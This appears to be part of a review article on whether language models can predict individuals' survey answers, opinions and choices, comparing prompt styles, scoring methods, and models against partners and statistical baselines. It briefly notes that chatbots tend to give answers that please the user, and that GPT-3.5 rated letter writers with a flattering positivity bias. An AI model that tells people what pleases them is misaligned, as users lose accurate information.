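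Thiha and colleagues' model learned from medical dilemmas and then predicted choices in similar situations. The political equivalent would be to predict a woman's answer to one question about taxes from her answers to a dozen others. An ordinary opinion survey also covers subjects such as immigration and same-sex marriage, and her answers on one subject are less useful for predicting her answers on another. A model trained on her opinions about one subject could do very well on that subject but no better than her partner on the rest of the survey.

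Scores also depend on the number of possible answers. The cancer questions and the workshop choices had only two, so a model that gets 80 per cent of such choices right could score much lower on an opinion questionnaire with five-point scales without being any worse at understanding people.

Relatives might also do better on opinions than on treatment. Many couples talk about elections, but few discuss whether they would accept a ventilator. In the Facebook study, friends correctly predicted 74 per cent of answers to evenly divisive political questions, while the surrogates correctly predicted 55 per cent of answers to medical dilemmas. Both kinds of question had two options. The studies covered different subjects and people, but it would be a mistake to assume that a model that beat these surrogates by 27 points would beat a partner by as much on political views.

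The medical studies test predictions of what healthy people say they would choose in an imagined illness. Even a perfect prediction of those answers may be a poor guide to what the same people would choose when ill. This weakness matters less for stated opinions, because a researcher predicting someone's stated opinion on immigration only has to match the answer on the form.

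## Prompts that ask the model to answer as the person would

A model can match someone's answer on a form without using any information about them if its own usual answer is the same. Whether it uses information about the person depends partly on what the prompt asks for. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a woman agrees that the government should reduce differences in income, and has her answers to 20 other questions. The researcher could ask a model in at least five ways.

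| Way of asking | Sample prompt |
|---|---|
| Plain question | "Do you agree that the government should reduce differences in income?" |
| "Answer as I would" | "Here are my answers to 20 other questions. Answer as I would: should the government reduce differences in income?" |
| "Predict how this person would answer" | "Here are a woman's answers to 20 other questions. Predict whether she would agree that the government should reduce differences in income." |
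| "You are this person" | "You are a 34-year-old nurse, and these are your answers to 20 other questions. Do you agree that the government should reduce differences in income?" |
| Probabilities | "Here are a woman's answers to 20 other questions. How likely is she to choose each option, from 'strongly agree' to 'strongly disagree', if asked whether the government should reduce differences in income?" |

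When asked the plain question, the model gives whichever reply its training has made most likely. If that reply is "agree", the model will be right about every target who agrees and wrong about all the others.

The prompt "Answer as I would" asks the model to predict the user's own answers. It suits someone who wants to test a chatbot on herself, but chatbots tend to give answers that please the user, and these may not be the answers she would give.

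When asked for a prediction, the model is in the position of an outside observer. It can combine the woman's earlier answers with what it has learned about people who answer that way. *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (2025), a study of conspiracy beliefs, uses this form: "predict how this individual would answer the given survey items".

Some prompts tell the model to play the person. Those of Geng, He and Trotta (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Chameleons?*, begin "You are a [man or woman] born in [year] living in [country]". A model can sound like someone and still get their opinions wrong. *Who are you?* (2026), which concerns whether machines imitate people more convincingly than their friends do, describes an earlier test in which fine-tuning was better at capturing everyday chat style, while methods that let the model look up stored material about the person did better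 on opinions and preferences.

Asking the model for probabilities also asks for a prediction, but the probabilities show how uncertain that prediction is. If only a one-word answer were allowed, a model that puts "agree" at 45 per cent and "neither" at 40 would give the same answer as a model that puts "agree" at 100 per cent.

Researchers sometimes ask the model both to answer as the person and to predict the person's answer. One prompt in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) tells the model that it is "simulating this participant" and in the next sentence tells it to predict how the participant will rate a message. Readers may therefore be unable to tell from a "digital twin's" reported accuracy which task the model was doing.

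The wording of the question matters for people too. A man may know that his wife would refuse a ventilator and still think she ought to accept one. He should answer "no" if a doctor asks whether she would agree to it, but he may honestly answer "yes" if asked whether it is best for her. On the income question, he might think lower taxes would benefit her while knowing that she votes for higher ones.

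In a fair comparison, the researcher asks both the partner and the model to answer as the person would. The researcher can also collect the partner's own opinions and ask the model the question without that instruction, to see how often the model's default answer matches the person's.

### First person against third person

Few experiments have changed only this part of the wording. The closest one for opinion questions is in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, by Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025). They had five openly available models answer 100 questions from American opinion surveys as members of eight groups, such as Asian men or Black women. Some prompts began "You are" and others "Think of". A third set gave the person's race and gender as replies in an interview, which the model then continued.

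The researchers compared the distribution of each model's answers with the real group's using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. When the prompt named the group outright, the best-performing model, OLMo-2-7B, had an average distance of 0.14 with both the "You are" and "Think of" formats and 0.12 with the interview format. Random answers scored 0.25. When the prompt indicated the group through a surname, such as "Ms. Garcia", all three formats scored 0.14.

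The interviewee also speaks in the first person, so the small gain seems to come from the interview format rather than the choice between "you" and "she". Third-person wording did not prevent caricature either. Lutz and colleagues also asked the models, always in English, to describe themselves as various people. When the prompt explicitly called the person Hispanic, the larger OLMo model answered in another language 72 per cent of the time after "You are" and 99 per cent of the time after "Think of", but never in the interview format.

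These scores measure how closely a model matches the answers of groups, not individuals. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the largest models tested, scored worse than random answering because it put more than 99.9 per cent of the probability on a single option in 88 per cent of cases. But it was good at identifying the option that most of the group chose, which would help it predict individuals' answers.

Two other experiments found larger effects on different kinds of question. In *CLASH* (2025), models judged high-stakes dilemmas from the viewpoints of people with different values, and did significantly worse when the researchers rewrote the questions in the first person. Descriptions of a person's values also usually shifted the models' judgments more with third-person wording. For safety, for example, first-person wording sometimes worked better, and the researchers suspect that training had already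 inclined the models toward safety.

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) replaced "Imagine you are a person who" with "Consider a person who" in questions about emotional situations. The overall pattern of emotions stayed much the same, but with the third-person wording the models rated distressing situations as less unpleasant, less unfair and less effortful. Third-person wording could therefore make a model underestimate how upset someone would say she was, though the same may not hold for her views on income differences.

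None of these experiments includes predictions by a friend or partner or measures accuracy on particular people's answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann knew of no published study before their own that had systematically compared ways of building digital twins. Their study varies how the prompt presents the personal data and whether the model reasons first. It is unknown whether changing "you are her" to "predict her answer" could make a model more accurate than a partner who would otherwise beat it. The effect on opinion questions is probably small, judging by OLMo's identical scores, but even a small effect could change the result if the model and the partner are almost equally accurate.

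### One answer or a probability for each option

Since September 2026, several companies have offered "decision models", language models that return a probability for every point on a rating scale and write no text. *Probable but Not Valid*, an audit from October 2026, tested 14 of them on a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. The 68 items covered the employees' own work performance, engagement and attitudes to change, so many were closer to self-description than to political opinion. For each of 100 employees, the models received 11 facts, such as age, education and position, and the instruction "Answer the statement as this employee would answer it".

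The audit scores these forecasts with the ranked probability score, a relative of the Brier score for ordered scales. On a scale with K points,

ranked probability score = Σ(Fₖ − Oₖ)² ÷ (K − 1)

where Fₖ is the probability that the forecast gives to answers up to and including point k, Oₖ is 1 if the person's answer is k or lower and 0 if it is higher, and the sum runs from k = 1 to K − 1. Lower is better. Suppose a model gives the five points of a scale probabilities of 10, 15, 20, 40 and 15 per cent, and the woman answers 4. The forecast scores 0.07. A forecast of 20 per cent for every point would score 0.15.

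If the researcher needs one answer, they can round the forecast's average of 3.35 to 3 or choose the most likely answer, which is 4. They could also draw an answer at random from the same probabilities, with a 40 per cent chance of drawing a 4. Rounding to 3 and treating that as certain would score 0.25, which is worse than the forecast made with no information.

Something similar happened in the audit. Its yardstick was the answer frequencies of 163 other employees, used as the same forecast for everybody.

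| Forecast | Compared with other employees' answer frequencies |
|---|---|
| Statistical model using the same 11 facts | 1% better |
| Decision models' probabilities | 6–55% worse |
| Equal probability for every option | 42% worse |
| Decision models' average, rounded to one answer | 48–105% worse |
| Ordinary language models, asked up to 20 times each | 41–104% worse |

The last row covers 31 models and at most 30 employees. The models gave nearly the same answer every time, so their forecasts were far too confident. Using only one reply from each model, as most studies do, gave even worse results.

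The probabilities did better than the rounded answers, so the poor results do not show that asking for probabilities is a mistake. The statistical model's gain of only 1 per cent indicates that the 11 facts were little help in predicting anyone's answers. The decision models ranked employees about as well as the statistical model did, but they were wrong about the average answer and exaggerated the differences between people. Mixing 5 to 25 per cent of each model's forecast with the frequencies of the other employees' answers brought the result to within about 1 per cent of the yardstick.

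The most likely answer is usually better for predicting one person, while random draws are usually better for reproducing the spread of opinion in a group. The choice can also change a model's ranking. On a measure of how closely a whole set of simulated answers resembles the real survey, the decision model Jev 1.13 would have placed 27th among 47 ordinary language models with rounded answers and fifth with its most likely answers. Researchers should therefore choose the method before seeing any scores.

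The order of the options also affects the model's answers. When Geng and colleagues listed "Disagree strongly" first instead of "Agree strongly", GPT-3.5 chose "Agree strongly" more often and "Agree" less often on a statement about the freedom of gay and lesbian people. Asking in both orders and averaging the answers would reduce this effect.

### A flattering reader of letters

The arrangement of a prompt can change the score even when the question and the evidence stay the same. *Can ChatGPT read who you are?* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2024) studied personality judgments, not opinions. In the study, 155 Czech people each wrote four short letters: a job application, an invitation from a holiday, a complaint and an apology. GPT-3.5 read one letter at a time and rated the writer on one of the Big Five traits. The four prompts put the task before or after the letter, with or without a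 definition of the trait.

With all four prompts, GPT-3.5 showed what the researchers call a positivity bias, tending to rate people as outgoing, agreeable, conscientious, calm and open to experience. When writers rated themselves as high in neuroticism, GPT-3.5 gave the same rating for only 6 to 31 per cent of their letters, depending on the prompt. When writers rated themselves as introverted, it did so for at most 8 per cent.

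The same bias helped on agreeableness, where 96 people rated themselves high and only 10 rated themselves low. GPT-3.5's ratings matched the high self-ratings for 84 to 91 per cent of the letters and the low ones for 5 to 15 per cent.

Unlike the experiments on first and third person, this study includes ratings by an acquaintance with whom the writer had a frequent and sincere relationship. The acquaintances came closer to the writers' self-ratings than GPT-3.5 did on every trait except agreeableness. On that trait, they recognised more of the disagreeable people than the model did (40 per cent) but fewer of the agreeable ones (70 per cent). The acquaintances gave their own view of someone they knew personally, while the model had a letter of about 200 words.

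Moving the task from before the letter to after it barely changed the average error for openness, which went from 0.52 to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 2, even though agreement among people who rated themselves high rose from 5 to 64 per cent. With the task first, GPT-3.5 had given almost everyone the middle score, which matched the self-ratings of nearly half the writers. The new order raised its ratings, so improvements for people who rated themselves high were offset by errors for those who had chosen the middle.

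Adding a definition of extraversion had a similar effect. When the prompt put the task first, the definition raised agreement on the extraverts from 70 to 87 per cent and cut agreement on the introverts from 5 per cent to zero. Anyone looking only at the extraverts would think the prompt had improved. Newer models may be less sensitive to these details than the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but the scoring problem would remain.

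### Demographics, earlier answers and reasons

Along with the question, the prompt can include facts about who the person is, their answers to other questions, or an explanation of why they hold a view. Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023), in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, made an early comparison using American survey questions. Without any information about the person, GPT-4 matched 53 per cent of answers. Demographics and political ideology raised this to 54 per cent, and adding up to 16 of the person's earlier answers raised it to 58 per cent. GPT-3, an older model, gained more from the same additions, rising from 43 to 47 and then 51 per cent. It reached 54 per cent when given the eight earlier answers most similar to the new question.

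That study's baseline was the model's default opinion, so part of the gain may have come from asking it to answer for somebody else. Small changes at the end of the prompt also affected the results. In one condition, GPT-3.5 left 59 per cent of the questions unanswered, but under 1 per cent after the researchers changed "Answer choice" to "Answer choice without explanation". Telling GPT-3 to think step by step lowered its accuracy by a point. In one case, its reasoning used the person's demographics but not their actual opinions.

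*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* compares how well demographics and earlier stances help models predict a person's opinions. The data came from 5,775 users of a debating website who had taken sides on propositions about topics ranging from God to chess. Nine small models predicted each user's most recent stances, after the researchers removed any earlier stance that was nearly a copy of the one to predict. They scored the models by macro F1, which gives "agree" and "disagree" equal weight, so always choosing the more popular side scores poorly.

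| Information about the user | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.5 |
| Demographics | 56.0 |
| Earlier stances | 56.5 |
| Both | 57.8 |

Demographics and earlier stances were about equally useful overall. Demographics helped more with politics and religion, where the profile often stated the user's ideology or faith, while earlier stances helped more with sport, entertainment, cars and travel. In some categories, the models did worse with both kinds of information than with one alone.

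In one example the researchers give, the model infers more than a user's profile supports. The profile gives his religious outlook as agnostic, and he has rejected the idea that people are God's main focus, but the model's reasoning refers to his "established atheism". The model predicts that he would deny that God is needed to explain the universe. That may well be right, but a friend who had talked to him about religion would probably not have called him an atheist.

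*PRIMEX* (Koncel-Kedziorski, Joshi and Paek, 2025) collected people's reasons as well as their opinions. It surveyed 858 Americans, who answered 30 opinion questions on food and medicine, economic inequality, and the United States in 2050. They also explained nine of their answers in writing and filled in an 18-item questionnaire about their worldview, such as whether they see the world as safe or dangerous. GPT-4o then predicted other answers given by 428 of these people. In one test, it was given some of each person's answers on all three subjects. In a harder test, it was given only their answers on food and medicine and predicted their answers on the other two subjects.

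| Information given to GPT-4o | Familiar subjects | New subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 42.4% | 39.2% |
| Demographics and earlier answers | 45.2% | 39.8% |
| The same, with worldview scores | 46.2% | 40.4% |
| The same, with written reasons instead | 48.1% | 40.2% |
| Everything | 48.3% | 40.7% |

Including people's reasons for their opinions improved predictions by three points on familiar subjects, but by less than half a point on new ones. If a woman writes that animals feel as people do, for example, that reveals a lot about her views on laboratory tests on animals and organic farming, but not much about her views on pensions. The most useful explanations were more than twice as long as the least useful, and their wording was closer to that of the questions the model had to answer.

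Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues also had a fine-tuned model invent a reason for each answer. These reasons contained no new facts about the person, but they raised accuracy on familiar subjects from 45.2 to 46.3 per cent. Over a third of the gain from people's own reasons may therefore come from spelling out what an answer implies, which a partner could presumably do without help. The remaining 1.8 points are a better estimate of what the people's own words added.

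Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, had more success predicting across topics. They asked 376 Americans for their views on 64 statements and gave GPT-4o eight of a person's answers at a time, with the request "Help predict a person's answers on a social attitudes survey". GPT-4o chose the right one of five options 45.2 per cent of the time when the eight statements resembled the target statement, and 41.9 per cent when they were about different topics. Ma and Powell put chance at 29.4 per cent. Statistical models trained on the participants' own answers scored 49.6 and 45.5 per cent when given the same eight answers, so GPT-4o was within about four points of the accuracy possible from those answers.

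Ma and Powell had chosen the dissimilar statements that best predicted the target statement in their survey, which may explain why their result seems to contradict the weak results on new subjects in *PRIMEX*. For example, views on climate change and on guns correlated at 0.58, although the statements were about different subjects. In *PRIMEX*, the model was given what the person had said about food and medicine, without any such selection. GPT-4o can apparently use a statement on one subject to predict an opinion on another if somebody has used other people's answers to choose a predictive statement.

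The model also overestimated how consistent people are. The correlations it implied between pairs of attitudes closely tracked the real ones (with a correlation of 0.77), but they clustered near −1 and 1, while the real ones ranged from −0.65 to 0.76. A model with this bias will do well on people whose attitudes fit the usual pattern, but badly on someone like a gun owner who worries about the climate. That person's partner probably knows about both the gun and the worry. Asking GPT-4o for probabilities improved the results only slightly.

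### Taking the data away and swapping it

The simplest way to check whether a model used the personal data is to give it the same instruction without that data. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by asking the model to predict a survey answer without describing anyone, repeating the request once for each participant. The comparison prompt should still ask for a prediction, because asking the survey question directly would change the task as well as the evidence.

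Personal data sometimes improves a model's predictions only slightly. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, models read people's Facebook posts and filled in a personality questionnaire as those people, then filled it in again without any posts. On a five-point scale, GPT-4's average error on openness was 0.58 without the posts and 0.50 with them. Two smaller models had errors of 0.47 without the posts, lower than GPT-4's error with them. With the posts, GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and 1.1 for the least open quarter. *Who are you?* cites digital twins that were built from more than 500 answers per person and only modestly outperformed a model without personal data.

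A model that predicts a person's answers better with their data than without it may not be using anything specific to that person, because almost anybody's data may help. A description of a real person can move the model away from its trained answer and towards what people usually say. For 12 of the 13 models in the audit of decision models, the average forecast across 100 employee profiles was closer to the employees' overall answers than the forecast made without a profile.

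The remedy is to keep the instruction and insert another person's data. If the model predicts a woman's answers equally well from a stranger's questionnaire, it has learned nothing about her in particular. Brockbank and colleagues' comparison with other participants' ratings, and Ahn and colleagues' shuffling of predictions, worked on the same principle. The stranger can be anyone, or someone of her age, sex, education and party. Suppose a model gets these results on 100 items:

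| Data in the prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55 |
| A random stranger's | 59 |
| A similar stranger's | 64 |
| Her own | 68 |

In this invented example, four of the 13 extra answers would come from having any person's data, five from knowing what kind of person she is, and four from knowing about her in particular. Only the last four would depend on the kind of knowledge a partner has and a pollster lacks.

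A related test in the audit replaced each decision model's forecast for an employee with that model's average forecast for everyone. The individual forecasts were better for seven of the 14 models, and no better or worse for the other seven. For all 31 ordinary language models, the pooled answers for everyone in the group predicted each employee better than the answers the model gave for that employee. The models had taken on each person's role as instructed, but their individual answers were too confident.

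## How much personal data adds to accuracy

Researchers have collected hours of interviews and hundreds of questionnaire answers from individuals to help models predict their other answers. With this data, the models' accuracy has ranged from slightly below to more than 13 percentage points above that of always giving the most common or average answer. The largest gain came in a study where the personal data and the test questions overlapped substantially.

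### Two-hour interviews

The study by Park and colleagues is the strongest evidence that personal data improves accuracy. In the original 2024 version, GPT-4o used a two-hour interview with each of 1,052 Americans to predict that person's answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey. About 69 per cent of its answers matched the person's own, which corresponds to a normalised accuracy of 85 per cent.

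When GPT-4o had only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology, its normalised accuracy was 71 per cent, and it got about 58 per cent of answers correct. The interview therefore improved accuracy by about 11 percentage points. A paragraph that participants wrote about themselves was no more useful than the four facts.

In November 2026, Park and colleagues released a revised version of their paper, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They repeated the predictions with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model from Anthropic, and dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions.

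| Information used | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (always the most common answer) | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers, compared across two weeks | 79.5% |

Guessing the most common answer is about 20 points less accurate than people are at repeating their own answers. Demographics raised accuracy above that guess by only one point, the interview by ten, and the interview and survey answers together by more than 13. Survey answers alone helped about as much as the interview.

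Part of this gain could come from looking up answers instead of predicting them. If a woman tells the interviewer that she opposes the death penalty, a model asked for her view on it only has to find that statement in the interview. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) warns about this kind of overlap between the interview and the questions the model is asked.

After removing the 27 questions, Park and colleagues found that the interviews still contained the answer to about one survey question in ten. If those questions were otherwise typical, and the interviews raised accuracy on them from 59 per cent to the 80 per cent that people manage themselves, the overall score would rise by about two points. In that case, most of the ten-point gain must have come from inference. The interviews gave the model some basis for inferring the answers to about another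 four questions in ten. For example, somebody who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

That example is a question of fact, and the General Social Survey contains many of these alongside its opinion questions. The interviews were more useful than the survey answers for questions about background, work, religion, class and well-being, but less useful for attitudes. The ten-point gain from interviews may therefore overstate how much they help with opinions. But using both together was better than using either alone in every part of the survey, by one to six points.

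A conversation much shorter than two hours might be enough. When the researchers randomly deleted 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. The remaining fifth came from all parts of the conversation, so the first 24 minutes alone might not have done as well. Reducing the transcripts to bullet points lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the facts people mentioned seem to have mattered more than how they expressed them.

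The same data helped the model predict answers to personality questionnaires but not choices in economic games. On the Big Five traits, the model's average error on a five-point scale was 0.65 with demographics and 0.47 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average score for everyone also gave an error of 0.65. In the games, no version of the model predicted choices clearly better than the average did.

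Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that builds simulations of this kind. The team designed the study and collected the data before the company was founded, but revised the paper afterward.

### Five hundred answers per person

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller benefit. The study, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, had 1,784 participants, according to Scimex's press release *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

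The personal data came from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset. Olivier Toubia and colleagues asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions over about two and a half hours. More than half of the questions (279) were about personality. Others tested reasoning and knowledge, measured economic preferences, or repeated well-known psychology experiments. Only 14 were demographic, though these included party and political ideology.

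Peng and colleagues, mostly at Columbia University, invited these people back for 19 new studies that measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as each participant, given the person's full profile, only the 14 demographic facts, or no information about them.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
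|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is not the share of answers that the model got right. It gives partial credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − |prediction − answer| ÷ length of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 when the person answers 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. An average score of 0.748 means the predictions missed by about a quarter of the scale on average, or one and a half points on a seven-point question. Hundreds of answers about a person raised the average score by 0.014 compared with no personal data, and by 0.002 compared with demographics. Chance could easily produce the 0.002 difference.

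The full profile improved the correlation across people more than it improved accuracy. For a question about feeling a lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographics to 0.555 with the full profile, while accuracy went from 0.892 to 0.907. To see how this can happen, suppose two people of similar background answer 2 and 4. A model that uses only their demographics might predict 3 for both and be one point off each time. With their full profiles, it might predict 3 and 5. It is still one point off each time, but its predictions now show which person feels less in control.

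An average correlation of 0.197 is weak all the same, and correlations were lower on political questions and on questions where one answer would look better to other people. (The correlation without any personal data isn't zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version.)

GPT-4.1 also changed its answers too little in response to the profile. Its answers with the full profile differed from its answers with no personal data by an average of 17.5 per cent of the scale, and from its answers with demographics by only 13.2 per cent. They differed from the person's own answers by 25.2 per cent. A summary a tenth as long as the profile worked about equally well, so the profile's length was probably not the problem.

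### How little of the individual signal the models found

The Columbia study did not compare its accuracy figures with the item-mean baseline. Ahn and colleagues made that comparison in August 2026, using predictions from the Columbia study and three other public datasets.

| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline | De-meaned R² of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia study | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
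| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| American election survey, 2016 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The baseline had a smaller average error than the models in all four datasets, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points. It had the advantage of using other people's answers to the same questions, but anyone who already had those answers would have predicted more accurately with the baseline than with the models.

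The last column shows only the individual signal, which in the Columbia study was 0.1 per cent with no personal data, 2.2 per cent with demographics and 4.4 per cent with the full profile. The figure doubled between demographics and the full profile but remained small. The election survey had the highest figure, although its predictions came from GPT-3, the oldest model in the comparison. This is consistent with political attitudes being easier to infer from basic facts about a person, but the figure comes from only four questions.

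Randomness in people's answers explains only part of these low figures. Using questions that participants in Twin-2K-500 had answered twice, Ahn and colleagues divided the variation in the individual signal into three parts:

- Random variation, which changed from one occasion to the other, made up 38.8 per cent.
- A person's general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people made up 6.4 per cent.
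- Stable views on particular questions made up the remaining 54.8 per cent.

A person's answers reflect both general tendencies, such as rating everything a little higher than most people do, and stable views on particular questions, such as liking jazz more than most people and cilantro less. These stable views account for most of the differences between people's answers, and they are hard to infer from a general description of a person.

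Ahn and colleagues then found that people's own answers from the earlier occasion predicted 58 per cent of this third part. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4.1, predicted about 10 per cent of it using the profiles.

It may seem odd that a person's own answer to the same question recovers only 58 per cent of their stable view. The reason is that the earlier answer is itself partly random. If random variation is equally large on both occasions, then

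share recovered = stable part ÷ (stable part + random part) = 54.8 ÷ (54.8 + 37.5) ≈ 59%

where 37.5 is the random variation in answers to particular questions. (The other 1.3 points of random variation come from shifts in people's general tendency.) The result is very close to the 58 per cent that Ahn and colleagues observed. Averaging several earlier answers would do better, because some of the randomness would cancel out.

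The 58 per cent is a poor target for a model, since nobody has a person's answer to a question they have never been asked. It does show that the models missed something real. A fairer comparison is a ridge regression, a standard statistical method, which Ahn and colleagues trained on the same profiles to predict departures from the average. Its de-meaned R² was 9.0 per cent in the Columbia study and 15.4 per cent in Twin-2K-500, two to three times the language models' figures. The regression had an advantage because it could learn from other participants how the profile related to each question. Still, the profiles clearly contained more information about people's answers than the language models used.

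The results also depended heavily on the type of question. On ten questions about whether people supported various policies, GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a quarter of the stable, question-specific variation. On 29 other questions, it recovered less than 1 per cent, although people's stable views varied nearly as much. The policy questions most resemble the stated opinions a friend might try to predict, so the overall figure of 10 per cent probably understates how well the model would do on an opinion survey.

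Fine-tuning did not solve the problem. After Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, its predictions varied almost as much as real people's answers do. But it recovered less than half as much of the question-specific variation as it had before fine-tuning, which means that much of the added variation was wrong. Kolluri and colleagues trained models on experiments from SocSci210. These models tracked individuals better than a model without that training on the experiments used in training, but not on new ones.

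### One-hour interviews and moral dilemmas

Interviews may reveal a lot about someone without showing what they would do in a particular situation. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), an AI interviewer questioned 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked ten open-ended questions about different areas of their lives, then three to five follow-ups based on their answers. Participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer. Most of the questions offered three or four courses of action. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, predicted their answers.

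| Information used | Score |
|---|---|
| Most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |
| GPT-5 with no personal data | 39.2% |
| GPT-5 with the ten main answers | 39.5% |
| GPT-5 with the full interview | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 with a summary of the interview | 38.8% |

All of the differences could be due to chance. With only 46 people, the study could have missed a small benefit, but the results make a gain of more than about three points unlikely. Replacing the personalised follow-up questions with four fixed ones for 26 of the participants barely changed accuracy (39.4 per cent instead of 40.2).

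Su and colleagues then checked whether the interviews lacked the necessary information or GPT-5 had failed to use it. They had Claude Opus 5.5 review 453 wrong predictions for any passage that would help a careful reader tell the person's choice from the alternatives. It found none for 85 per cent of the errors. In a separate check, Claude picked out relevant passages without seeing the person's answers or GPT-5's predictions. The option these passages seemed to favour was right less often than the most common answer.

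This is easy to believe, because a man can talk at length about valuing loyalty without revealing whether he would report a friend who had stolen from their employer. The interviews did help GPT-5 predict personality. Given two guesses, it correctly named people's Myers-Briggs type, a popular classification of personality into 16 types, 54 per cent of the time with the interviews and 33 per cent without them.

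The judgment that evidence was missing came from another language model, which may have overlooked hints that a person would notice. A wife reading the same transcript could also draw on what she knew about how her husband had treated his friends. But for these dilemmas, the transcript alone gave a model little basis for predicting anything other than the most common answer.

### Demographics on their own

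The clearest negative result comes from tests that gave language models only a person's demographics. In the July 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, no model predicted answers better than a simple table of each demographic group's most common answer. On American social attitudes, the table and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, were both right about 59 per cent of the time, and a logistic regression was right about 62 per cent of the time.

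The models' main error was predicting that people are more typical of their group than they are. Political views explain about 10 per cent of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in people's answers and up to 67 per cent in the models'. A model told that someone is conservative may therefore give the stereotypical conservative answer even on a subject where conservatives and liberals hardly differ. The larger models in the study exaggerated group differences at least as much as the smallest one.

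Park and colleagues' newer results show similar accuracy. Given demographics, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 60.4 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 62 per cent that a statistical model achieved using five demographic facts. Using a newer model therefore didn't make a short list of facts much more informative about an individual, since those facts do little to distinguish people who share them.

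### Predicting a choice with no personal data

A model can still predict well without any information about the individual. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, the study of choices between life stories, economists gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same pairs of stories as the human participants and told it only to answer as an adult living in the United States.

GPT-5.4's choices correlated with a person's choices at 0.33 when it answered directly and 0.36 when it reasoned first. The choices of another person who saw the same pair of stories correlated at only 0.22. People chose each story about half the time overall, so these correlations convert easily into rates of agreement:

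agreement = (1 + correlation) ÷ 2

GPT-5.4 matched a person's choices 66 to 68 per cent of the time, and another person matched them 61 per cent of the time. When participants saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice 74 per cent of the time.

The model did better than another person mainly because it was good at identifying the more popular choice. Suppose 71 people in 100 choose the first life and 29 choose the second. Two people picked at random will agree about 59 per cent of the time (0.71² + 0.29²), but a predictor that always chooses the first life will be right 71 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the individual. People's choices vary with their tastes and from day to day, and both make one person's choice a poor predictor of another's.

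The economists built a statistical model to separate these causes. They estimated that people chose as if at random 30 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 did so less than 9 per cent of the time, and it identified the life that most people truly preferred in 86 to 92 per cent of pairs.

By the same estimates, a predictor that always identified the majority's preference would be right about 71 per cent of the time. One that knew each person's true preference would be right 85 per cent of the time, because it would correctly predict the 70 per cent of choices that reflect that preference and half of the 30 per cent that are random. A predictor would need to know something about the individual to gain any of the 14 percentage points in between.

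Giving GPT-5.4 personal data added almost none of those points. The economists first added the person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then answers to eight questions that seem directly relevant, such as how important it was to the person to live a long life or be financially comfortable. With both kinds of information, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when the model answered directly, but fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it reasoned first. The information changed many of the model's choices, but the new choices were wrong about as often as the old ones.

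The other people in this comparison were strangers choosing a life for themselves. A friend who tried to guess the person's choice could also rely on what most people want, and adjust for what they knew about the person.

### Why the results differ

The difference between the results of Park and colleagues and those of the Columbia study is much larger than it appears from their headline figures. In Park and colleagues' study, adding interviews and survey answers closed about 65 per cent of the gap between the model's accuracy with demographics alone and people's self-consistency. The Columbia participants answered the new questions only once, so their self-consistency on them is unknown. On 17 earlier tasks in *Twin-2K-500*, it was 81.7 per cent on a similar measure. If that figure applies to the new questions, the full profile closed only about 3 per cent of the gap.

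The results probably differ mainly because the personal data relates more closely to the test questions in some studies than in others. Park and colleagues' model could use a person's answers to most of the General Social Survey to predict the rest. Someone's low confidence in Congress and the press is good evidence about their confidence in other institutions. In the Columbia study, the model mostly had to use personality and reasoning tests to predict opinions about subjects such as hiring by algorithm. Su and colleagues' model had to use life stories to predict responses to invented dilemmas. *PRIMEX* found a similar difference between familiar and new subjects.

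In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee and Perelli (2026) found the same pattern for groups rather than individuals. Personal data from unrelated sources rarely improved on basic demographics, largely because it came from a different population. Data from surveys on the same subject helped more as the number of earlier answers grew.

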